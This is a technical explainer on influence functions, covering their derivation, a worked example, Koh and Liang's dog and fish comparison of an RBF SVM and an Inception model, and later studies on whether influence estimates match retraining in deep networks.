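# Influence functions on dog and fish images: how an RBF SVM and an Inception network use their training data

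## What does an influence function measure?

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. It is a form of training data attribution, which scores each training example by its effect on a model's behaviour. The technique comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. One of their demonstrations compared two image classifiers that both labelled a fish correctly but depended on their training images in different ways.

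The direct way to learn which training images a prediction depends on is to delete one, train again on the rest, and see how the prediction changes. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call this method, leave-one-out retraining, the "conceptual gold standard", and influence estimates are usually judged against it. Doing this for each of n examples takes n + 1 training runs (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*), or 55,001 for the set of handwritten digits that Koh and Liang used. The starting parameters and the order of the examples also vary randomly from run to run, so a single rerun mixes the effect of the deletion with noise. Halving that noise takes about four times as many runs.

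Leave-one-out retraining has weaknesses as a standard even when there is enough compute to do it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that its results are sensitive to the randomness of retraining and that it tends to miss the effects of groups of examples. If a training set holds two nearly identical photographs, for example, deleting either one changes the model little because the other remains. Both photographs therefore score close to zero, even if deleting the pair would change the model a good deal. An influence function estimates the same one-at-a-time effect, so it has the same limitation.

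Long before deep learning, statisticians had a substitute for retraining that took less computation. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study its robustness to small changes in the data. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, gave the result that Koh and Liang build on. The early problems were small by current standards, and one of Cook and Weisberg's had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

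### The derivation

A training example z is an input together with its correct label, and the model's parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on z. The empirical risk R(θ) is the average loss over all n training examples, and training is the search for the parameters θ̂ that minimise it. Koh and Liang include any regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, in the loss. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the empirical risk at θ̂, and it describes how sharply the risk curves near θ̂.

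Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε. Training then minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the minimum shifts to a new point θ̂(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0. Rearranged, this is the influence of z on the parameters:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Extra weight on z moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on z. The inverse Hessian makes this move large in directions where the risk is nearly flat and small in directions where moving would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

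What people usually want to know about is a prediction, so take a test example z_test and apply the chain rule. The influence of z on the test loss is

dL(z_test, θ̂)/dε = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Each training example already carries a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it amounts to setting ε to −1/n. The two minus signs cancel:

predicted change in test loss on removing z = (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

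A training example z is helpful if its value is positive, meaning that removing it would raise the loss on the test example, and harmful if its value is negative, meaning that removing it would lower that loss. A training image that is helpful for one prediction may be harmful for another. The sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, which makes helpful examples negative, but they reverse the sign in their plots. Hammoudeh and Lowd define it as the effect of removal, so helpful examples are already positive.

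Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. In that model, the influence of a training image is a product of terms for whether its label matches the test label, how poorly the model fits each of the two images, and how similar they are. The similarity term is x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x, where x stands for an image's pixel values. Without H⁻¹, it is plain pixel overlap, which is never negative because pixel values are never negative. Every 7 would then be helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 harmful. With H⁻¹, many of the 7s were harmful, so influence and visual resemblance can differ even in a linear model that works directly on pixels.

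### A worked example: the mean of three numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter θ, estimated from the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss (y − θ)²/2. The risk is lowest at the mean, so the estimate is 3. The gradient of the loss on a number y is θ − y, which is −3 for the number 6, and the Hessian is 1. The influence of 6 on the estimate is −1 × (−3) = 3. Removing 6 changes its weight by −1/3, so the predicted shift is −1/3 × 3 = −1 and the predicted new estimate is 2. The actual new estimate is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

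Suppose the test target is 0. The test loss at θ = 3 is 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the formula predicts a change of (1/3) × 3 × (−3) = −3. The loss in fact falls from 4.5 to 1.125, a change of −3.375. The same sums for the other two numbers give:

| Number removed | Predicted estimate | True estimate | Predicted change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 | +2 | +3.5 |
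| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 | +1 | +1.625 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | −3 | −3.375 |

For this target, training examples 1 and 2 are helpful and 6 is harmful. The estimated influences have the right signs and order, but their magnitudes are all too small.

The gap arises because the influence function approximates a curve with a straight line. Heo and colleagues point out that the method makes two such approximations, one for the parameters and one for the test loss. In this example the exact estimate is θ̂(ε) = (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε), whose slope is 3 at ε = 0 and grows steeper as the weight on the number 6 decreases. This happens because removing 6 lowers the Hessian from 1 to 2/3, while the influence formula still uses 1. Dividing by 2/3 instead gives the exact shift of −1.5.

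The test loss is also curved. Its slope is 3 at θ = 3 but flattens as θ falls towards the target, so a straight line exaggerates the improvement from any given shift towards the target. When 6 is removed, this exaggeration offsets part of the shortfall in the parameters. When 1 or 2 is removed, both errors make the prediction too small. Removing 1, for example, raises the loss by 3.5, but the predicted increase is 2. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found a similar pattern when they removed groups of real data. Influence tended to underestimate the actual effect, except for groups with a negative predicted effect on the test loss.

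This matters more when one example supplies a larger share of the curvature. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct the parameter estimate in models such as logistic regression by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h, the example's leverage, measures that share. For a mean of three numbers, h is 1/3 and the factor is 1.5. For a mean of a thousand numbers, the correction is about 0.1%. However, a large training set does not always make the error small. They found that ordinary influence functions underestimate the effect of removing examples, even in logistic regression, when the model has about as many parameters as examples, or more.

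### Assumptions and computation

The derivation requires a loss that can be differentiated twice, so that the Hessian H exists. It also requires the risk to be strictly convex, with a single minimum. Koh and Liang assume that H is positive definite there, meaning that the risk curves upward in every direction, which guarantees that H has an inverse. Finally, θ̂ must be at the minimum, because the algebra starts from a gradient of zero. Neural networks usually don't meet the requirements that the risk be strictly convex and that θ̂ be at the minimum, because their risk can have many minima and engineers often stop training before reaching one.

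Stopping training early does only limited harm to comparisons between training examples. Koh and Liang consider reweighting an example z near a minimum and then taking one Newton step, which moves the parameters to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. They show that the resulting parameter change is the sum of the progress further training would have made anyway, which is the same for every z, and a change due to z, which the influence formula estimates.

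The Hessian's size is a separate obstacle. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang's digit classifier has only 7,840 parameters, but its Hessian has about 61 million entries. They don't build the matrix, because the formula only requires the vector s = H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test, θ̂), which they approximate by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. Multiplying a vector by one example's contribution to H takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

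One of their procedures estimates s by starting from v = ∇L(z_test, θ̂) and repeating the update "new estimate = v + (I − H) × old estimate", where I is the identity matrix and H is approximated at each step from a randomly drawn training example. For example, if H = 0.5 and v = 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1 / 0.5 = 2. The loss has to be scaled so that the series converges. Once s is known, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one dot product. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, list computing s first as one of the method's main computational advantages over retraining. However, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that a good approximation of s can take thousands of iterations for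 a single test example.

When the Hessian has zero or negative curvature in some direction, the usual remedy is damping, which means adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, before inverting. This raises the curvature in every direction by λ, so λ has to be large enough to outweigh any negative curvature. Among directions of positive curvature, damping changes the inverse most where the curvature is small. With λ = 0.01, the inverse drops from 1 to about 0.99 in a direction of curvature 1, but from 1,000 to about 91 in a direction of curvature 0.001.

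Damping also changes what the influence function estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared distance from the trained parameters, so the estimate describes a model that stays closer to those parameters. In the example of the mean, λ = 1 would halve the predicted shift from −1 to −0.5. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the user also has to choose λ, often with no true answer to tune it against.

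### The 2017 checks against retraining

Koh and Liang tested their estimates on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their first model was a logistic regression over all ten digits, which meets the assumptions. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it in either direction, and retrained the model with each of those images removed in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. The random procedure for approximating s was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps each, fewer steps in total than there were training images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

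Influence functions were harder to apply to a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained to distinguish 1s from 7s. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary and penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of it or too close to it. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is positive for a correct classification and grows with distance from the boundary. The graph of this loss is two straight lines that meet in a kink at s = 1. Because straight lines have no curvature, the Hessian contains only the regularisation term, and the influence estimates came out far too large.

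To fix this, Koh and Liang kept the trained SVM but calculated influence with a smooth loss, t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)), which approaches the hinge loss as t shrinks. The smooth loss has strong curvature near the hinge's kink, which provides information the hinge loss lacks. With t = 0.001, the predictions for the 100 most influential training images correlated with the actual changes in the original hinge loss at R = 0.95. Pearson's R runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely points follow a straight line. At t = 0.1, R was 0.91, so the result was not very sensitive to t. Koh and Liang used the same smoothing to calculate the SVM's scores in the comparison on dogs and fish.

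The remaining check tested the method where its assumptions did not hold. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network on a tenth of the MNIST training set for 500,000 iterations. The network had not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping with λ = 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of R = 0.86.

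That is a good result for a model that violates the theory's assumptions, but the test was narrow. The network had only 2,616 parameters, a third as many as the logistic regression, because repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. The 100 images were those with the largest estimated influence, so R doesn't measure how well the method ranks the thousands of others. R would also be high if every prediction were too small by the same factor. The retraining ran for 30,000 steps from the already trained parameters, which keeps the model near the point where the influence formula takes its derivatives. Retraining from a random start is a harder test, and later work on deeper networks found that influence functions often fail it.

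## What did the dog and fish comparison show?

For the comparison, Koh and Liang took 900 training photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

The first model was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares images by their raw pixels. The kernel gives two images x and x′ the similarity k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖² is the squared distance between their pixel values. Similarity is 1 for identical images and falls toward 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by γ.

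The second model used Inception v3, a leading image-recognition network at the time. Koh and Liang started from pretrained weights, froze every layer except the top one, and trained that layer on the dog and fish images. The frozen layers turn each photograph into a fixed list of 2,048 numbers, called its frozen features, and the top layer is a logistic regression on those features.

They then picked one test photograph of a fish that both models labelled correctly. For each model, they estimated how much every training image influenced the loss on that photograph, using the smoothed hinge loss for the SVM. They plotted these estimates against each training image's squared pixel distance from the photograph.

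For the SVM, influence shrank as pixel distance grew, and training images far from the test image had almost none. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs were mostly harmful. For the Inception model, influence was much less correlated with pixel distance, and both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang also showed the two most helpful images for each model. The Inception model's pair shared the distinctive markings of clownfish, while the SVM's pair resembled the test image only superficially.

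The SVM appeared to rely on training images with similar pixels, and the Inception model only partly on images with similar content. The clownfish images that helped the Inception model had similar content, but some of its most helpful images were dogs.

### Why the SVM's scores fall with distance

Most of the SVM result follows from the choice of kernel. An RBF SVM is a linear classifier on a set of features φ(x) that nobody has to write out, because the calculations only need the products φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) = k(x, x′). Let the label y be +1 for a fish and −1 for a dog, and let s = y wᵀφ(x), where w holds the model's weights. The regularised risk is the average of the smoothed hinge loss ℓ(s) over the n training images, plus (λ/2)‖w‖². The influence formula then becomes

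predicted change in test loss on removing x = (1/n) · y_test y · ℓ′(s_test) ℓ′(s) · φ(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x).

The slope ℓ′ is never positive, so the product of the two slopes is never negative. The sign of the score therefore depends only on whether the labels match and on the sign of the last factor.

The Hessian is λI plus the average of dᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training images, where dᵢ is the curvature of the loss on image i. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting matrices of this form, gives

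φ(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x) = (1/λ) [k(x_test, x) − k_testᵀ (nλD⁻¹ + K)⁻¹ k_x].

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training images, and D is a diagonal matrix of the curvatures dᵢ. The vector k_test lists the kernel values between the test image and each training image, and k_x lists them for x.

The first term in the brackets is the plain kernel similarity. It is always positive, so on its own it makes every fish helpful and every dog harmful. It also shrinks quickly with distance. If it is 0.1 at some squared distance, it is 0.01 at twice that squared distance and 0.0001 at four times.

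The second term is a correction for the other training images, which constrain how far the model can move. Suppose only one of them, x_s, has any curvature. The correction is then k(x_test, x_s) · k(x_s, x) / (1 + nλ/d_s), which is largest when x_s lies halfway between the test image and x. At that midpoint, if k(x_test, x) is 0.0001, each of the two kernel values in the correction is 0.1, so the correction can approach 0.01. That is enough to make a distant fish slightly harmful, but its score is still tiny compared with those of nearby images. Such corrections could explain why nearby fish were "mostly" helpful rather than always helpful.

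A training image can be close to the test image and still have a small influence score. The smoothed hinge loss is almost flat for images that the SVM classifies correctly by a wide margin, so ℓ′(s) and the influence of those images are both close to zero.

Koh and Liang expected the SVM's scores to fall with distance, and compared the kernel to a soft version of nearest-neighbour matching. This pattern is a useful check that influence functions recover a known property of the model. But the pattern depends on γ, because a small enough γ would give even the most distant images kernel values well above zero.

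### How a dog can help the model recognise a fish

The formula for the Inception model has the same structure, with the frozen features x in place of φ(x):

predicted change in test loss on removing x = (1/n) · y_test y · (1 − p_test)(1 − p) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x,

where p is the probability that the model gives to an image's correct label. For a dog, y_test y is −1. A dog can therefore help only if x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x is negative.

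Inception's frozen features are averages of outputs whose negative values the network has set to zero, so, like pixel values, they are never negative. Therefore, if a training image of a dog helps the network classify a fish, the sign of its influence must come from the inverse Hessian.

A case with two features shows how this works. Let the test fish have features (1, 0), let a training dog have features (0.3, 1), and let

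H = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The plain product is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 1 = 0.3. The inverse of H is (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]], so the product with H⁻¹ is (0.3 − 0.8)/0.36, or about −1.39. Multiplying by −1 because the labels differ gives a positive score, so the dog is helpful.

When the dog counts for more, a calculation without H⁻¹ lowers both of the model's weights, in proportion to 0.3 and 1, so the test fish's fish score falls. But the entry 0.8 in the Hessian means that the two features tend to occur together in the training images, so lowering both weights would change the predictions for many of those images. With H⁻¹, the first weight rises by 1.39 units and the second falls by 2.11. The dog's fish score still falls, by 1.69 units, because the dog has much more of the second feature. The test fish has only the first feature, so its fish score rises.

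If the off-diagonal entry of H is c instead of 0.8, the product is (0.3 − c)/(1 − c²). The dog is harmful when c is below 0.3 and helpful when c is above 0.3. A training fish with the dog's features would get the opposite score, so a fish can harm the classification of another fish.

This mechanism does not require a deep network, and it also explains why some 7s are harmful in Koh and Liang's digit model. The mix of helpful and harmful images within each class is therefore weak evidence that the Inception model has learned anything about what the photographs show.

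The factor (1 − p) also affects which images rank highest, because it gives more influence to images that the model fits poorly. In a related experiment on dogs and fish, the training image the model was least confident about contained both animals. It gave that image's label a probability of 77%, and the next lowest was 90%. The factor is 0.23 and 0.10 for these two images, compared with 0.001 for an image at 99.9%. A "most helpful" image may therefore rank highly partly because it is unusual or ambiguous.

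### What the frozen layers leave out

Because only the top layer was trained, the "Inception" scores come from a logistic regression with about 2,048 parameters. Its risk is convex, so the usual objection that influence functions are unreliable for deep networks does not apply directly. Regularisation is still necessary because, with 1,800 images and 2,048 features, the unregularised risk is completely flat in at least 248 directions, so its Hessian has no inverse.

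The influence scores also cover only the training of the network's top layer. The layers below it were pretrained on ImageNet, which is also the source of Koh and Liang's dog and fish images. ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes include anemone fish, another name for clownfish, so pretraining had probably already produced features that pick out clownfish. If a clownfish photograph was in both training sets, removing it from the 1,800 images and retraining the top layer would not remove its effect on the frozen features.

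The scores therefore estimate which of the 1,800 images mattered to the top layer, given features that already existed. They don't identify the images from which the network learned to recognise clownfish markings, and that omission could be large. *A Data Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that a pretrained model's properties strongly affect how well it transfers to a new task, and cites some evidence that the pretraining data may matter as well.

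### How accurate are the scores on frozen features?

Koh and Liang did not report leave-one-out retraining for the dog and fish comparison, but Koh and colleagues later tested influence functions on the same images and the same kind of frozen features. They trained a logistic regression on those features that reached 98.5% test accuracy. They then removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training images, retraining the model after each removal, and did the same for four other datasets. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the datasets and the quantities they measured. Influence functions ranked the groups well by effect, even where their estimates of its size were badly wrong.

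Rubinstein and Hopkins returned to the dog and fish features to study a model with more parameters than training examples. Their logistic regression reached 98.3% accuracy, and they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the images, roughly 2 to 90 at a time. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects of these removals, while rescaled influence functions, which apply the 1/(1 − h) correction, came much closer to the results of retraining. They show this in plots and do not give an overall error figure.

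For logistic regression, the leverage is h = (1/n) p(1 − p) xᵀ H⁻¹ x, where H is again averaged over the training images. The term p(1 − p) is 0.18 for an image at 77% confidence but only 0.001 at 99.9%. So, other things being equal, the correction is largest for poorly fitted images, which already tend to have high scores.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also varied the strength of regularisation on the dog and fish data. The two methods agreed when regularisation was strong, because a large penalty dominates the Hessian and removing a few images hardly changes it. When regularisation was weak, ordinary influence functions became inaccurate.

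A second paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), studies how these errors grow with the number of features d. It compares influence functions with a Newton step that recalculates the Hessian after the removal, and names last-layer training by logistic regression as a direct application. For random features and the removal of one random example, the Newton step's error scales as d/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap between the two methods scales as d^(3/2)/n², a factor of √d larger. The proof requires d to be far below √n, which is about 42 for 1,800 images, so it does not cover the dog and fish model. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for random removals outside that range.

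These errors do not undermine the finding that dogs can be helpful. Koh and colleagues showed that, when a single example is removed, the Newton step's estimate of the change in a linear model's test prediction is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. Since h is less than 1, this division makes the estimate larger but can't change its sign, so a dog with a positive score is still helpful under the more accurate Newton step.

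The ranking is less reliable, because images with different leverages get different corrections. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested ordinary influence functions on another set of frozen features, from photographs of cats and dogs, and found that they ranked groups of images in the wrong order. The two images that Koh and Liang displayed as most helpful might therefore not be the two whose removal would do the most damage.

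Koh and Liang did retrain the Inception model's top layer in a different experiment, which used influence to alter training images. The model had correctly classified 591 of 600 test images. For each of these 591, they made changes too small to see to one training image and retrained, which flipped the prediction for 335 of them (57%). Altering two training images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Influence could therefore be used to find changes that affected this model's predictions. However, they altered the images in many small steps and retrained after each, so the experiment does not test how well a single influence score predicts the effect of removing an image.

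### Two changes at once

Even with better estimates, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the image representation from the effect of the classifier, because the two models differ in both. Koh and Liang reported results on these photographs for two of the four possible combinations of representation and classifier.

| Classifier | Raw pixels | Frozen Inception features |
|---|---|---|
| RBF SVM | Influence falls with pixel distance; nearby fish mostly help and nearby dogs mostly harm | No result |
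| Logistic regression | No result for dogs and fish; on digits, images with the same label can be harmful | Influence is much less correlated with pixel distance; dogs can help |

An RBF SVM on the frozen features would be the most informative addition. By the derivation above, its scores would fall with distance between features, not pixels. If its most helpful images were also clownfish, the representation would be enough to explain why clownfish are helpful. A logistic regression on the raw pixels of the dog and fish images would show whether helpful dogs appear without Inception's features, as the results on digits suggest they would.

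Without those experiments, my best guess from the formulas is that the clownfish probably reflect the features and the helpful dogs reflect how a linear classifier handles overlapping features.

Measuring distance in pixels also makes a contrast between the models more likely, because the RBF kernel is a function of pixel distance, while the Inception model's top layer never receives the pixels. Koh and Liang's attack shows how much pixel distance and feature distance can differ. It moved training images by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class centre in pixel space, but by about the full average distance in Inception's feature space. A plot of influence against feature distance would have shown whether the Inception model also relied more on training images close to the test image in that space.

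### One test image

The published comparison covers only one test image, a fish. Koh and Liang report similar trends for other test images in their digit experiment, but not for the dogs and fish. They describe the Inception scores as much less correlated with pixel distance but give no correlation for either model. They also don't report the SVM's accuracy, so it is unclear whether its correct answer on this fish was typical.

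A helpful image may also have so little effect on the test loss that the model would still predict the correct label without it. Han and Ghosh (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, address this by searching for a small set of training examples whose removal would change the model's decision. They point out that removing a set chosen by influence is not guaranteed to change the decision. In a demonstration with 100 synthetic points and a linear classifier, their method needed to remove 11 points when it retrained after each removal, and 13 when it used an approximation.

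No one seems to have published a replication of the comparison between the two models. Later uses of the dataset cover only the Inception network. *torch influence*, a software package for computing influence functions, includes an example that trains the top layer of Inception v3 on the dog and fish images and finds the most helpful and harmful ones.

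## Do influence functions predict retraining in deep networks?

In the dog and fish experiment, training adjusted only a convex top layer, and influence functions rank the effects of removing training examples well in that setting. They are much less reliable when training adjusts every layer of a deep network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the estimates matched retraining in small networks but often not in larger ones. Other researchers have since questioned whether the retraining was a fair standard, and a newer method that takes more computation closely predicts the effect of removing a small amount of training data.

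### From Iris to ImageNet

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. Their networks were small enough that they could compute and invert the Hessian exactly, which ruled out errors from approximate inversion. They chose the test flower with the highest loss, took the most influential sixth of the training flowers, and removed these one at a time, retraining after each removal. Each retraining run started from the already trained parameters (a warm start) and lasted 7,500 steps, compared with 60,000 for the original training.

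In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, so the estimate used damping of 0.001. Weight decay is part of the training loss, so it also constrains the retrained model, whereas damping changes only the estimate.

Influence estimates were also less accurate for larger networks. Their rank correlation with the results of retraining fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network's width grew from 8 to 50 units, and it fell as the number of layers increased.

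They then moved to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network they chose the test images with the highest and the median loss. For each test image they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, retraining each time from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives Pearson and rank correlations for the highest-loss image in networks trained with weight decay. The networks are all convolutional and are listed in order of increasing depth.

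| Network | MNIST (Pearson / rank) | CIFAR-10 (Pearson / rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, 2,600 parameters | 0.95 / 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.46 / 0.36 |

The estimates were again accurate for the small CNN, which resembles the one in Koh and Liang's 2017 check. They were less accurate for the deeper networks on both datasets, but the drop was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because networks of similar depth have less spare capacity on CIFAR-10, which is a harder task.

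Correlations from 40 points are imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.51 for the correlation of 0.24, and about 0.91 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.95. The gap between the small CNN and ResNet-50 on MNIST is too large to be sampling noise, but many of the smaller differences could be noise.

Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 scored higher without it (0.79 / 0.73), though the difference is within the sampling noise. An 18-layer ResNet also improved without it, from 0.64 / 0.42 to 0.72 / 0.69, but ResNet-50 fell to 0.32 / 0.14. Basu and colleagues used the same weight decay, 0.001, for every network, and they suspect that different networks need different amounts. In one deeper Iris network, raising weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 improved the rank correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

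Accuracy also depended on the choice of images. For the median-loss test image, LeNet's correlations on MNIST dropped to 0.28 / 0.29, and ResNet-50's on CIFAR-10 to 0.24 / 0.09. In the small CNN, the estimates were accurate for the most influential training images but much less so for images at the 30th percentile of influence. Accurate estimates for a misclassified test image and its top-ranked training images are therefore weak evidence of accuracy for other pairs.

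The ImageNet test used a ResNet-50, two random test images and the 50 most influential training images for each. All correlations were below 0.15. However, the retraining results were noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, so the effect of removing one is probably far smaller than these changes.

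The extra training would leave the ranking unchanged if it shifted every retrained model by the same amount, but training involves randomness, so the shift can vary between runs. The low ImageNet correlations could therefore come from bad influence estimates, bad measurements of the effect of retraining, or both. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead of single images, which should have larger effects.

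### Possible causes

Basu and colleagues attribute part of the error to curvature, arguing that a first-order approximation is less accurate where the loss is more sharply curved. In the Iris networks, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, grew with depth as the estimates got worse.

This is a correlation, and steepness alone does not cause errors. If the loss were exactly quadratic, a Newton step with the recalculated Hessian would find the new minimum however steep the curve. Errors occur when the curvature changes between the old and new parameters, which steepness indicates only roughly at best.

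The flattest directions may matter more, because the inverse Hessian magnifies them. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) found that the largest eigenvalue of an 18-layer ResNet's feature covariance matrix was over 100,000 times the smallest. Small changes to the data along a low-variance direction could therefore change attribution scores a lot. They calculated worst-case bounds on such changes but did not test whether this sensitivity explains the mismatch with retraining.

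Approximate inversion seems to be a smaller problem, at least on Iris, where the random procedure Koh and Liang used gave only slightly lower correlations than the exact inverse, although the gap widened with depth. Nobody can compute the exact inverse for large networks, so this comparison can't be made there. Bae and colleagues offer a different explanation, that in deep networks the formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function rather than the result of retraining.

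### Was the retraining a fair test?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the tests might be at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on rank correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. Weight decay still helped in their experiments.

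Unlike in the original experiment, they retrained only the top layer after removing a training flower, and they calculated influence only for that layer's parameters. With the lower layers fixed, the training problem is convex, as it is for the top layer of the Inception model, and errors that arise when all the layers change together could not appear. They also removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, not the most influential ones.

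A non-significant result also does not rule out an effect of size. On MNIST, Epifano and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply from a small fully connected network to larger models, which they describe as consistent with the earlier findings. Their reply casts doubt on the Iris trends but not on the main result for larger networks.

They also criticised rank correlation as a measure. In their example, two sets of estimates both had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with retraining, ignoring the sign, but only one set resembled the actual changes in loss. Rank correlation can therefore make poor estimates look good, but that would not explain low scores. It can also understate how good estimates are when many effects are near zero, because the order of those effects is then mostly noise. That may be why LeNet had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 but a rank correlation of only 0.51 on MNIST. ResNet-50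 scored poorly on both measures.

The criticism of warm-start retraining is stronger. When Epifano and colleagues tracked the test loss during retraining, it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the parameters had left the original minimum. Basu and colleagues had reported similar correlations whether they retrained from the trained parameters or from scratch, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for large datasets. Epifano and colleagues could not establish where or why the procedure fails.

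### How repeatable is leave-one-out retraining?

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) tested how much influence scores depend on arbitrary details of training. Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, or As from Bs. They then compared the scores from pairs of networks that differed in only one of random initialisation, data order and batch size.

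They ran the same test on leave-one-out retraining and on four alternative attribution methods. TracIn adds up an example's effects over the course of training. Representer point selection scores examples using the network's last hidden layer, and Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos compare the gradients of the training and test examples. The table gives the average rank correlation between paired networks on the 0s and 1s. The TracIn result is for the version that uses saved checkpoints.

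| Method | Different initialisation | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Representer point selection | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Karthikeyan and Søgaard call all of these methods extremely sensitive. That fits influence functions, whose scores for one network were almost unrelated to the scores for another. The other methods were much more stable, though their top examples still often differed between networks. With these methods, two networks with different initialisations shared between 55% and 62% of their highest-scoring tenth of examples, compared with 26% for influence functions and about 10% by chance.

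A stable method can still be inaccurate. Representer point selection, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos were among the most stable methods, but they did worst when Karthikeyan and Søgaard used their scores to detect training examples that an attacker had planted.

The leave-one-out retraining result matters most because it limits how well any estimate can do. If the noise in separate runs was independent, even a method that perfectly predicted the average effect of each removal would have a correlation with a single run of at most the square root of the correlation between two runs. The Pearson correlation between runs with different initialisations was 0.043, so the limit is about 0.2. The tasks were also very easy, with accuracies of 95% to 100%, so removing one example may have had little real effect to measure.

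This limit does not apply directly to the tests by Basu and colleagues, because warm-start retraining begins from the same trained model each time, which removes one source of variation. But a low correlation is hard to interpret without also measuring how well repeated retraining runs agree with each other. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several trained networks, which made all the methods more stable.

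### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, took the opposite approach and removed the randomness by fixing the initialisation and the order of the data, so that the same training set always produces the same model. They asked how that model would have turned out with different data.

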